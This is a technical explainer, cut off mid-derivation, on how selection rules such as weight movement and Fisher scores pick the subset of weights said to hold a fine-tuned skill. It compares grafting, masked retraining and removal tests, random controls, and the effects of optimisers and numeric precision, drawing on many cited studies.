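# How the Selection Rule Shapes Which Fine-Tuning Subnetwork Is Found

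## Masks over fine-tuning updates and three ways to test them

Fine-tuning trains a neural network on a particular task after it has already learned from a large body of general data. This can change all of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, but researchers often report that a small subset, sometimes well under 1%, accounts for nearly everything the model learned in fine-tuning. They find such a subset with a selection rule, such as taking the weights that changed most or those to which the model's errors are most sensitive. Two rules applied to the same model may select different subsets, and researchers may claim that each one holds the skill.

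Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, looked for rows of weights whose deletion would make a chat model refuse harmful requests (a row is all the weights that feed one output of a layer). They selected the top 1% of rows with each of two methods for tracing an output back to the parts of the network that produced it, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Across four models, only 3–6% of the selected rows appeared in both selections, yet both methods led to edits that produced refusals. These edits deleted whole weights rather than the changes made by fine-tuning, but the same problem arises when locating a skill in those changes. Any claim that a subset of them contains the skill has to specify what the subset was shown to do, which depends on the test.

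### Updates, masks and budgets

The loss is a single number that measures a model's error on its training examples, and it is high when the model does badly. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Pretraining does this on a very large general dataset. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, using either worked examples of the task or, in reinforcement learning, rewards for good outputs.

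Write θ⁰ for the list of pretrained weights and θ¹ for the list of fine-tuned ones (the raised figures are labels, not powers). The update is the difference between them:

Δ = θ¹ − θ⁰

A mask m assigns a one to each weight in the selected subset and a zero to every other weight. The budget is the share of all weights that the mask may select. With a billion weights and a budget of 1%, the mask contains at most ten million ones. Some masks assign a single zero or one to a whole group of weights, such as a row or a type of layer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) varies the selection with the position in the text that the model is processing.

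Grafting gives the selected weights their fine-tuned values and leaves all the others at their pretrained values:

θ(graft) = θ⁰ + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A mask of all ones gives back the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros the pretrained one.

### Grafting, retraining and removal

| Test | Model it produces | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grafting | θ⁰ + m ⊙ Δ | Whether the subset's values from the full run are enough |
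| Masked retraining | Training from θ⁰ with the gradient multiplied by m at each step | Whether the subset can learn the task while the other weights stay fixed |
| Reverting | θ¹ − m ⊙ Δ | Whether the finished model depends on the subset's updates |
| Zeroing | (1 − m) ⊙ θ¹ | Whether the finished model depends on the subset's weights, pretrained content included |

*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) uses grafting, which involves no further training, to locate skills. It reports that fewer than 8,500 weights could recover over 95% of a fine-tuned model's accuracy.

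Masked retraining discards the values from the full run and restarts the selected weights from θ⁰. They can settle at quite different values, but sometimes they end up close to those from the full run. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, selected every weight that reinforcement learning had changed and retrained only those, on the same data with the same settings. The retrained models matched or beat the fully trained ones on every task, and every weight was within 0.0001 of its value from the full run. Part of that agreement is expected, since the weights outside the mask barely change in either run.

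Removal tests start from the fine-tuned model and either revert the chosen weights to their pretrained values or set them to zero. Reverting removes only the update, whereas zeroing also removes what the weights held from pretraining. The results can differ greatly. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside a subset to zero instead of to their pretrained values, even subsets holding 90% of the weights failed without retraining. A large drop after zeroing may therefore reflect damage to general abilities that the task needs. Deletion can also produce internal states that did not occur in training. Eswar and colleagues accept this objection in principle and respond by comparing deletions of equal size and checking that the edited models still write fluently and comply with harmless requests.

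A subset can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) reports both grafting and reverting tests on the same parts of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, after fine-tuning its last six blocks in five image-classification settings. One mask covered the value and output weights of the attention layers, which determine what information those layers pass along. On synthetic financial charts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.136 to 0.985. Reverting the value-output updates did not reduce accuracy, but grafting the same updates onto the pretrained model raised its accuracy to 0.822, which is 81% of the full improvement. A researcher who ran only the reverting test would have concluded that these updates were unimportant, while one who ran only the grafting test might have concluded that they contained the skill.

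Reverting a subset produces θ¹ − m ⊙ Δ, which equals θ⁰ + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ, so reverting a subset is the same as grafting everything outside it. If reverting does no harm, the rest of the update is enough without the subset, but we still don't know what the subset could do alone. In the chart model, the rest included updates to the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each position of the input separately, and these updates recovered 99% of the improvement when grafted alone.

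Removing updates can also reduce accuracy even when grafting them alone recovers much less than the full improvement. On aircraft recognition, reverting the value-output updates lowered accuracy by six points, while grafting them alone recovered only 43% of the improvement. One would expect similar results wherever an update's effect depends on other updates.

Retraining and grafting the same parameters can also give different results. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output, and training only the biases is an established way to fine-tune with fewer resources. On all four datasets where Panigrahi and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning, it came within 0.3 points. But the biases made poor grafts when their values came from a full fine-tuning run. Presumably a full run improves the model mostly by changing the other weights, so the biases never reach the values they would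 need on their own.

### Rules before training and rules after it

Most selection rules belong to one of four families. Movement rules select the weights with the largest updates, ignoring sign. Gradient and Fisher rules select the weights where a small change would most affect the loss or the model's output probabilities. Learned-mask methods train the mask itself so that the grafted model performs well. Damage rules select the weights whose removal hurts performance most.

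The families differ in when a researcher can apply them. A gradient score requires only the pretrained model and some task examples. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, scored the weights of the language model BERT before any fine-tuning, fixed the mask, and trained only the top scorers. With 0.5% of the weights, they matched ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. A researcher can apply a movement rule only after a full fine-tuning run, because the rule measures the update that the run produces. Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Salience-Aware Sparse Fine-Tuning Strategies for Language Models*, cite this as a drawback. A learned mask also requires the fine-tuned model if the method works by improving a graft, as does a damage rule if the pretrained model lacks the skill in question.

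A mask made before training is a prediction, and masked retraining is the natural way to test it. A mask made after training uses information from the full run, which may partly explain its success if it retrains well.

Rules also differ in whether they judge weights singly or together. Most scores rank weights one by one. The researcher computes a score sᵢ for each weight i, sorts the scores, and sets mᵢ = 1 for the top k. This is cheap, but it takes no account of how the chosen weights combine. Two weights that do the same job may both score highly although one of them would do, and a pair that helps only jointly may never reach the top. A search over whole sets looks instead for the mask with at most k ones that gives the lowest loss after grafting:

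minimise L(θ⁰ + m ⊙ Δ) over all masks m with at most k ones

Nobody can try every mask, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose just 10 weights out of 100. Practical searches are therefore approximate, and the mask they find may depend on the starting point.

### What "matches full fine-tuning" leaves unstated

The claim that a subset matches full fine-tuning is incomplete without a metric, a tolerance, a budget and a control.

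The choice of metric can change whether updates appear to matter, even on a single model. When Liao and colleagues reverted the value-output updates in the chart model, accuracy stayed at 98.46%, but the average margin (the correct class's score minus that of the highest-scoring other class) fell from 7.58 to 6.06. The updates had contributed to the margin, but too little for reverting them to change the model's answers.

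Tolerance is slippery because a percentage of accuracy differs from a percentage of improvement. In one of their flower-classification settings the pretrained model already scored 0.787, and fine-tuning took it to 0.990. An empty mask therefore "recovers" 79% of the fine-tuned accuracy. The value-output graft recovered 55% of the improvement, which works out at 91% of the accuracy. Liao and colleagues report the fraction of the improvement:

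recovery = (grafted accuracy − pretrained accuracy) / (fine-tuned accuracy − pretrained accuracy)

This is the more demanding figure, and the better one wherever the pretrained model has a head start.

Stated budgets may not all count the same weights. Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, warn that a "number of parameters" can mean the weights a method trains or the weights it ends up changing. They list one method, diff pruning, as changing 0.5% of the weights while training the equivalent of 200%. A percentage also depends on which weights are included in the total. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, select weights inside a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added alongside the frozen model. Ten thousand entries are about 0.05% of a 20-million-weight adapter, but less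 than 0.001% of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues set no budget in advance. Their mask contains the weights that moved by more than 0.00001, which came to roughly 5% to 30% of the total.

Testing a selected mask also requires a random control, which is a mask of the same size chosen at random. Without one, a match with full training is weak evidence about the selection rule. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) drew 20 random masks, each with a 1% budget, and used them for reinforcement learning on small Qwen2.5 language models. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training, with learning rates tuned separately for the masked runs. At that budget and in that setting, a match by a carefully selected mask shows only that the mask is sufficient, as possibly very many other subsets are.

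Random masks do not always perform this well. Sehanobish and Lovering trained 10,000 adapter entries of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 9.5% before training, 9.8% after training randomly chosen entries, and 64.2% after training entries chosen by gradient. When they instead trained the same model on written examples, with 50,000 entries and a different set of benchmarks, random selection scored 61.6% and the two gradient-based rules scored 61.9% and 62.1%. The contrast with Adewuyi and colleagues may be partly due to the far smaller budget or the use of an adapter. Because results for random masks differ between settings, a random control is needed in each one.

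Selection rules often favour certain layers, so a rule might beat a plain random mask by finding the right layers while choosing no better than chance within them. A layer-matched control accounts for this by randomly selecting the same number of weights or rows in each layer as the mask under test. Eswar and colleagues built such controls for one of their methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. For hateful requests, deleting the selected rows gave a refusal rate of 0.81, against an average of 0.27 for the controls. However, the unedited model already refused about 0.49 of these requests. The random deletions had made it refuse less, so the gap between mask and control overstates how much deleting the selected rows increased refusals.

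Liao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for grafting, with ten layer-matched random masks per setting. On the charts, the value-output weights recovered 75% of the improvement in loss and the random masks about 56%, although each random mask held only about a sixth of the matrix weights in the tuned blocks. The selected weights recovered more than the random masks in all five settings. But the random masks matched them only in number and layer, not in the total size of the updates they kept. If the value-output weights moved further than the average weight during fine-tuning, that alone could explain part of their advantage.

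## Selecting weights by how far they moved

Movement rules are the simplest to apply, since they need only the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. But the "largest" update can be defined in several ways, and the definition affects which weights enter the mask.

### Absolute, thresholded and relative movement

The absolute version scores each weight by the size of its update, sᵢ = |Δᵢ|, and keeps the top k. The threshold version keeps every weight with |Δᵢ| > τ, where τ is a small tolerance, and sets no budget. The relative version divides each update by the weight's original size, sᵢ = |Δᵢ| / |θᵢ⁰|. Absolute and relative scores can rank the same two weights in opposite orders:

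| Weight | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Absolute movement | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.000 | 2.020 | 0.020 | 1% |
| B | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 50% |

With room for one weight, the absolute version selects A and the relative version selects B. A tolerance of 0.00001 lets in both.

Absolute and relative rankings each have a drawback. In an attention layer, the value and output matrices act one after the other, so multiplying the first by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged. This rescaling makes absolute updates ten times larger in one matrix and ten times smaller in the other, which can reorder the whole ranking, while relative updates stay the same. But relative rankings favour weights that started near zero. A weight that goes from a billionth to two billionths has moved by 100%, yet the change barely affects the model's output. Dividing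 each update by the typical size of the weights in its matrix is a compromise that avoids both problems.

All these scores measure net movement. A weight that travels a long way during training and then comes back scores zero.

### The changed weights in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues used the threshold version, with a tolerance of 0.00001, to compare ten pairs of public models from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed worked examples, only 6–15% were unchanged. Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, instead found most of the updates in the intermediate layers.

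A weight can be unchanged after training even if training computed an update for it. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that rounding erases an update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*).

The tolerance also matters, more for some models than for others. Raising it from 0.00000001 to 0.00001 increased the unchanged share from 68.1% to 68.5% for DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model. For the Eurus model with the highest figure in the study, the unchanged share rose from 71.8% to 96.0%, so the "changed" subset shrank from 28% of the model to 4% with no difference in the training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) uses a tolerance of 0.000001 and warns that updates below it are not necessarily exactly zero.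 Figures from studies with different tolerances are not directly comparable.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to any fixed tolerance because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with the size of the number. They count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.1% of the larger of its values before and after training. Across their models, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but many of the newer models changed more than the earlier figures suggested.

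Mukherjee and colleagues tested masked retraining with two methods. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the average over five tests was 40.3 after full training and 41.9 after masked retraining. With PRIME, which scores a model's own answers as it trains, the score on 500 mathematics problems was 69.8 after full training and 72.2 after masked retraining. At the original tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched between the two DPO models, and 90.5% between the two PRIME models. The experiment had no random control, so these matches are weak evidence for movement as a selection rule.

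The PRIME run also shows that a mask based on net movement can miss weights that were updated during training. About 20% of the weights ended up changed, 72% never changed, and the other 8% received updates that cancelled out, so the mask excluded them.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to the data. A model needs little adjustment when it trains on text it was already likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The size of the changed set therefore partly reflects how familiar the training text was, regardless of what the model learned from it.

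### The same pattern in distillation

Reinforcement learning may change few weights because it usually gives a model only one reward for a whole answer, or because the model trains on familiar text that it wrote itself. On-policy distillation helps separate these two explanations. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model provides a target for every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so the student gets plenty of feedback while still training on its own text.

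Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, compared seven pairs of models before and after this kind of training. At a tolerance of 0.00001, between 64% and 83% of the weights were unchanged. In the closest comparison, they trained the same 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, R1-Qwen, in two ways with the same teacher. On-policy distillation left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers left 26.6% unchanged. Scaling the tolerance to the typical weight in each matrix gave 89.5% and 27.5%, so the difference does not depend on using an absolute threshold.

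Their data also provide a public example of how much the counting method matters. Yu and colleagues report that 77.9% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning turned R1-Qwen into DeepScaleR, while Zhu and colleagues report 53.8% for the same two models. Most of the gap is probably because DeepScaleR's weights were released at higher precision and Yu and colleagues rounded them to bfloat16 before comparing.

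Masked retraining again came close to full training, this time in experiments that also tested a random mask of the same size. On competition mathematics, R1-Qwen started at about 27% and peaked at 35.5% after full distillation, 35.1% when only the previously changed weights could move, and 32.9% with the random mask, so even the random mask gave most of the improvement. On geometry problems with images, a different model peaked at 55.7%, 54.2% and 52.3% under the same three conditions. The movement mask beat the random one by about two points both times, but each setting had only one random mask, so the true advantage could be smaller or larger.

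These masks contain at least 17% of the weights. Smaller masks capture much less of the update. In the seven distillation pairs, the 1% of weights that moved furthest in each matrix accounted for 11–23% of the total squared movement, and the top 5% for 39–59%. A 1% movement mask therefore misses most of the movement, but we can't infer from this alone how much of the skill it misses.

### How far the changed sets agree between runs

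If selecting weights by movement identified a fixed part of the model, repeated runs should change mostly the same weights. For each pair of runs, the table gives the share of the smaller set of changed weights that is also in the larger set. It also gives the Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either, which can be calculated from the published set sizes. The figures in brackets are the overlaps expected if the two sets were unrelated.

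| Source | What differed between the runs | Share of smaller set in larger (chance) | Jaccard overlap (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Random seed | 60.6% (36.7%) | 0.43 (0.22) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Training data | 67.1% (36.7%) | 0.24 (0.12) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 0.27 (0.09) |
| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning or distillation, R1-Qwen | 67.5% (22.1%) | 0.41 (0.11) |
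| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning or distillation, image model | 75.0% (33.2%) | 0.25 (0.10) |
| Yu and colleagues | Teacher | 78.5% (30.2%) | 0.39 (0.12) |
| Yu and colleagues | Training data | 72.3% (30.2%) | 0.56 (0.18) |

Every overlap figure should be reported with its chance level because large sets overlap a good deal by accident. If one run changes 36.7% of all weights, about 36.7% of any randomly chosen set of weights will be among them. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs from R1-Qwen and found Jaccard overlaps of 0.55–0.60 in the matrices of one block. These overlaps are higher than almost anything in the table, but so many weights had changed that chance alone would give 0.37–0.47.

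*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) should not count as separate evidence for these results. It appeared two months after Mukherjee and colleagues' paper and repeats its main ranges, its conjecture about masked retraining and its 72–8–20 division of the PRIME weights. It also puts the chance level for two seeds at about 20%, while Mukherjee and colleagues put it at 36.7%.

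All seven overlaps are well above chance, but they are weak evidence for a fixed location. Even between runs that differed only in random seed, two-fifths of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. When the overlap persists across different training data, the shared weights more plausibly reflect something about the pretrained model than any one skill.

One possible explanation for the overlap is weight size. Small weights need only small updates to register as changed, and they register in every run. In the typical matrix of R1-Qwen, the smallest tenth of the weights made up 37% of the weights changed by distillation and 30% of those changed by reinforcement learning. By a rough calculation from these figures, two runs that shared only this bias toward small weights would overlap about 1.6 times as much as chance predicts, while the observed overlap was 3.1 times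 chance. Dividing the weights into finer size groups would probably explain more of the overlap. A random control matched for weight size would show how much remains unexplained, but the published chance levels treat all weights as equally likely to change.

Zhu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the structure of the pretrained matrices steers updates away from their dominant directions. To test this, they rotated the weights in chosen layers of a Qwen3 model without changing what the model computed. When they trained the rotated model, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the overlap comes from the pretrained weights rather than the task. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

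### How the optimiser changes the ranking

An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient g, with a learning rate η that is the same for all weights:

θ ← θ − η g

Adam, the standard choice for language models (usually in a variant called AdamW), keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the recent gradients and v of their squares, and moves the weight by

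θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals g and √v equals the size of g. The two cancel, and the weight moves by about η however large or small its gradient is.

Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.00001 at every step and weight B a gradient of 0.0000001, a hundred times smaller. After 100 steps of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, A has moved by 0.0001 and B by 0.000001. With the usual tolerance of 0.00001, only A counts as changed. After 100 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.000001, both have moved by about 0.0001, so both count as changed.

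Adam can even reverse the order. If A's gradient keeps its size but points the other way in 25 of the 100 steps, SGD still moves A fifty times as far as B. Adam moves A only about half as far as B, because B's gradient never changed direction. A weight's rank by movement under Adam therefore depends heavily on how consistent its gradients were, and much less on how large they were.

The effect on real models is large. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems with four optimisers. RMSProp rescales each step as Adam does but uses the current gradient instead of the average m. SGD with momentum averages the gradients but does not rescale the steps. The table shows the share of weights that moved by more than 0.00001 and the mean score on six benchmarks.

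| Optimiser | Rescales each weight's step | Changed, 8-billion model | Changed, 1.7-billion model | Score, 8-billion | Score, 1.7-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 8.7% | 8.9% | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 13.5% | 13.6% | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| SGD | No | 0.01% | 0.06% | 70.0 | 56.8 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 0.01% | 0.06% | 67.3 | 57.7 |

SGD and AdamW reached similar scores, but AdamW changed well over a hundred times as many weights. The difference depends on AdamW's rescaling of gradients, not its averaging of them. The researchers conjecture that rescaling enlarges small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. In one AdamW run, the effective learning rate, η divided by √v, ranged from about 0.1 to 100 across the weights, so AdamW scaled some gradients about a thousand times as much as others.

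Part of the gap may come from overall step size. The SGD learning rate of 0.1 was near the bottom of that range, so most weights took smaller steps under SGD than under AdamW. In a separate test on the larger model, SGD reached a comparable reward with a learning rate ten times higher, which presumably moved more weights past the tolerance. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect, where raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. Still, movement alone can't support a claim that a skill occupies 9% of a model, or 0.01%, if a different optimiser gives the other figure at about the same performance. The counts also don't show whether the few weights that SGD changed are among those that AdamW moved furthest.

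The optimiser is one of several influences on which weights appear to change. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, also list training data close to the model's own output, the geometry of the pretrained weights and limited numerical precision. These explanations are compatible, and each implies that a movement mask reflects more than what the task required.

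### Whether equal movement means equal effect

Ranking weights by how far they moved assumes, without a general reason, that equal movements affect the model's behaviour equally. A weight multiplies an input, so moving it by 0.01 changes the result by 0.01 times that input. If one weight's input is usually near zero and another's is usually large, equal updates will have very unequal effects.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, tested how much large updates coincide with sensitive weights, those where a small change most affects the model's output probabilities. The measure compares the actual updates with random ones of the same total size in each matrix. A value of 1 means that large updates fall on sensitive weights no more than they would by chance. Supervised fine-tuning scored 1.2–1.3 and reinforcement learning 1.1–2.0. DPO ranged from 0.8 to 5.3, but the highest values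 may partly reflect rounding in the stored weights. So in most stages, how far a weight moved is a poor guide to how sensitive the model is to it.

Another of Shiromani's tests kept the size and position of every update but assigned the signs at random. For five models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, this reduced the estimated effect on the output probabilities by a factor of 354 to 1,226. For supervised fine-tuning, the factor was only 3.0–3.5. These results show that most of a reinforcement-learning update's effect comes from how its parts combine, which a weight-by-weight ranking cannot measure. They do not imply that grafting a movement mask will fail, because the graft keeps the correct signs.

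Closely approximating such an update does not always require selecting the weights that moved furthest. In a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, Shiromani kept a random tenth of the updates from reinforcement learning and multiplied them by ten to make up for the rest. The resulting model's output probabilities differed from the fully trained model's by 2% as much as the original model's did. With a random hundredth, multiplied by a hundred, the figure was 22%. Ordinary grafting does not enlarge the updates it keeps, so a movement mask and a random mask may compare differently there.

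## Selecting weights by gradient and Fisher information

Gradient and Fisher rules can score the weights of the pretrained model, so their rankings do not depend on a fine-tuning run or its optimiser. Several of these scores have almost the same formula, and researchers sometimes use one name for two of them, but they can rank the same weights very differently.

### Three scores from one set of gradients

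For an input x and an output y, let hᵢ(x, y) be the rate at which the log probability of y rises as weight i increases:

hᵢ(x, y) = ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ

In ordinary supervised training, the loss on an example is minus the log probability of its label, so hᵢ is the example's gradient with the sign flipped. Given N labelled examples (xₙ, yₙ), the scores for weight i are:

- Absolute average gradient: |(1/N) Σₙ hᵢ(xₙ, yₙ)|
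- Empirical Fisher: (1/N) Σₙ hᵢ(xₙ, yₙ)²
- Diagonal Fisher: (1/N) Σₙ E[hᵢ(xₙ, y)²], where y is the model's own output for xₙ and E averages over the outputs it might produce

Suppose a weight's gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another. The average is 0, so the first score is 0. Both squares are 1, so the empirical Fisher is 1. In general, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. A weight with large gradients therefore has a high empirical Fisher whether those gradients have the same sign across examples or opposite signs that cancel out.

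A zero average gradient means that a small change to this weight alone would not lower the loss. But the two gradients may no longer cancel once the other weights have changed, which is a reason to prefer a squared score when choosing weights for a long training run.

The diagonal Fisher depends on the model's probabilities. For example, suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no" and answers "yes" with probability p. Suppose also that, for one of its weights, h is 2(1 − p) when the answer is "yes" and −2p when it is "no".

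| Probability of "yes" | Label in the data | Squared gradient for that label | Diagonal Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Either | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.0004 | 0.0396 |
| 0.99 | No | 3.9204 | 0.0396 |

When the model is undecided between "yes" and "no", the two Fisher scores agree whatever the label. When it gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the empirical Fisher from a single label is 99 times too low if that label is "yes" and 99 times too high if it is "no". Averaged over many labels, the scores agree again if 99% of the labels are "yes", because the data then match the model's probabilities.

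### Labels or the model's own outputs

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of the Fisher, because its labels come from the data and not from the model. Some statisticians also use the name "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. In the machine-learning sense, the empirical Fisher and the Fisher approach each other as the model's predictions come to match the true labels, as *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (2024) also notes. Kunstner and colleagues doubt that real models often get close enough for this to help.

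Their main concern is optimisation, where the size of each score affects the step. A mask uses only the ranking of the scores, so it may tolerate cruder ones. Sung and colleagues built 0.5% masks for BERT from both versions, and both averaged 82.5 on the GLUE validation sets. This is weak evidence that the cruder score is enough in general, because they computed the scores through a new, randomly initialised output layer, and most GLUE tasks have two classes. If the untrained layer gave both classes a probability near one half, the squared gradients would hardly depend on the label. The two versions could differ more for a language model that writes whole answers, since its own answers may be nothing like the reference ones.

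The choice between exact and empirical Fisher scores can matter when a method uses the scores' magnitudes. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, used Fisher scores as penalties that discourage a network from changing weights important to earlier tasks. On a sequence of small image-classification tasks, exact Fisher scores gave 84.9% accuracy, the empirical Fisher 83.3%, and no penalty 69.5%. The first two figures each have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Computing the exact score on only 500 examples gave 84.6%, and van de Ven recommends saving time this way rather than using a cruder formula.

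The diagonal Fisher is computed from the model and the prompts, without labels or rewards, so a run that rewards correct answers and a run that rewards wrong ones would start with the same Fisher mask. The mask selects weights that strongly influence what the model writes in response to those prompts, and its only link to the skill being located is the choice of prompts.

A weight's "influence" here means how much the model's output distribution shifts when that weight alone changes. For a small change δ to weight i, the shift is proportional to Fᵢδ², as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁷ entries for the larger version of BERT, which has 330 million weights. The diagonal contains only one number per weight and leaves out all the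 interactions between weights.

Fisher scores also depend on how the network happens to be scaled. Rescaling an attention layer so that the value matrix's absolute updates become ten times larger also makes that matrix's Fisher scores 100 times smaller, so its weights move up the movement ranking and down the Fisher ranking.

### How FISH Mask works

The method that Sung and colleagues applied to BERT is called FISH Mask, short for "Fisher-Induced Sparse uncHanging", and has four steps.

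1. Estimate: run the pretrained model on some labelled examples, compute each example's gradient separately, square it, and average the squares. Most of the experiments used 1,024 examples and the empirical Fisher, which is cheaper to compute.
2. Rank: sort the scores of all the weights in the model together and take the top k. No layer has a quota. A new output layer always enters the mask.
3. Fix the mask: keep the same selection for the whole run.
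4. Train: fine-tune as usual, but update only the selected weights.

On the GLUE test sets, a 0.5% Fisher mask averaged 82.6, full fine-tuning 82.5, and a random mask of the same size 76.8. The gap between the two masks was largest on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where the Fisher mask scored 61.6 and the random mask 43.2. On STS-B, a test of how similar two sentences are, the random mask scored 87.7, while the Fisher mask and full fine-tuning both scored 86.5. The value of the selection rule therefore varied a lot between tasks, even in this fairly favourable setting.

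In the first step, as few as 32 examples were enough to produce masks that reached the best validation performance. Perhaps the highest-scoring weights stand out so clearly that a few examples identify them, or many slightly different rankings train equally well. The GLUE scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether the masks from 32 and 1,024 examples contained the same weights.

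Fixing the mask worked much less well without pretraining. When Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch, full training reached 93.9% accuracy. A fixed 0.5% Fisher mask reached 78.5%, and choosing a new Fisher mask after every pass through the data raised this to 90.5%. A random mask redrawn just as often reached only 74.8%, so the gain can't come only from training more weights over the course of the run. Presumably the Fisher scores of an untrained network soon go out of date.

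### Squaring before or after averaging

Computing a separate gradient for every example is slow, because the usual software returns only the average over a batch. Van de Ven found that popular continual-learning libraries square this batch average instead. For random batches of B examples from a large dataset, the expected result is

ḡ² + s²/B

where ḡ is the average gradient and s² is its variance across examples. With B = 1 this is the empirical Fisher. As B grows, the variance counts for less, and the ranking approaches that of the absolute average gradient. A batch containing just the +1 and −1 examples scores 0. If the variance is much larger than ḡ² for most weights, moderate batches will barely disturb the empirical Fisher ranking, which may be why Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, found that masks from per-example and batch squares trained about equally well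 on a 3-billion-weight Llama model.

Adam already stores a running average of squared batch gradients, called v. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, asked whether v could replace a separate Fisher computation. Unlike the diagonal Fisher, v is computed with the data's labels, squares gradients after averaging them over the batch, and includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different. Even so, masks based on v averaged 82.3 on GLUE with BERT, compared with 82.4 for the empirical Fisher and 73.2 for random masks.

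It is unclear which test produced these figures. Li and colleagues describe resetting the unselected weights of a fine-tuned model to their pretrained values, which is grafting, whereas the original method uses masked retraining. They also give the budget as 50% but label their results 0.50%. A random graft that kept one update in 200 would be unlikely to score 73.2, so either the budget was 50% or the models were retrained. The two scores are nearly tied either way, but this would be a weaker result at 50%, because a mask that large can include many unimportant weights without lowering the score.

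Getting the stored values without extra computation requires having already trained the model with Adam, so a mask made from them loses the main practical advantage of FISH Mask. Using them also saved little time here, because the ordinary Fisher computation took about 87 seconds per task.

A mask based on v should not resemble a movement mask, because Adam shrinks gradients most for the weights with the largest v.

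### The Fisher ceiling on the gradient

Zhang and colleagues derive a direct relation between a weight's diagonal Fisher and the gradient it can receive. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward r. Training tries to raise the expected reward, and the expected gradient for weight i is

gᵢ = E[r hᵢ]

where E averages over prompts and over the model's own answers. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so a change that makes some more likely must make others less likely. It follows that hᵢ averages exactly zero over the model's own answers. Subtracting the prompt's average reward r̄ therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

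gᵢ = E[(r − r̄) hᵢ]

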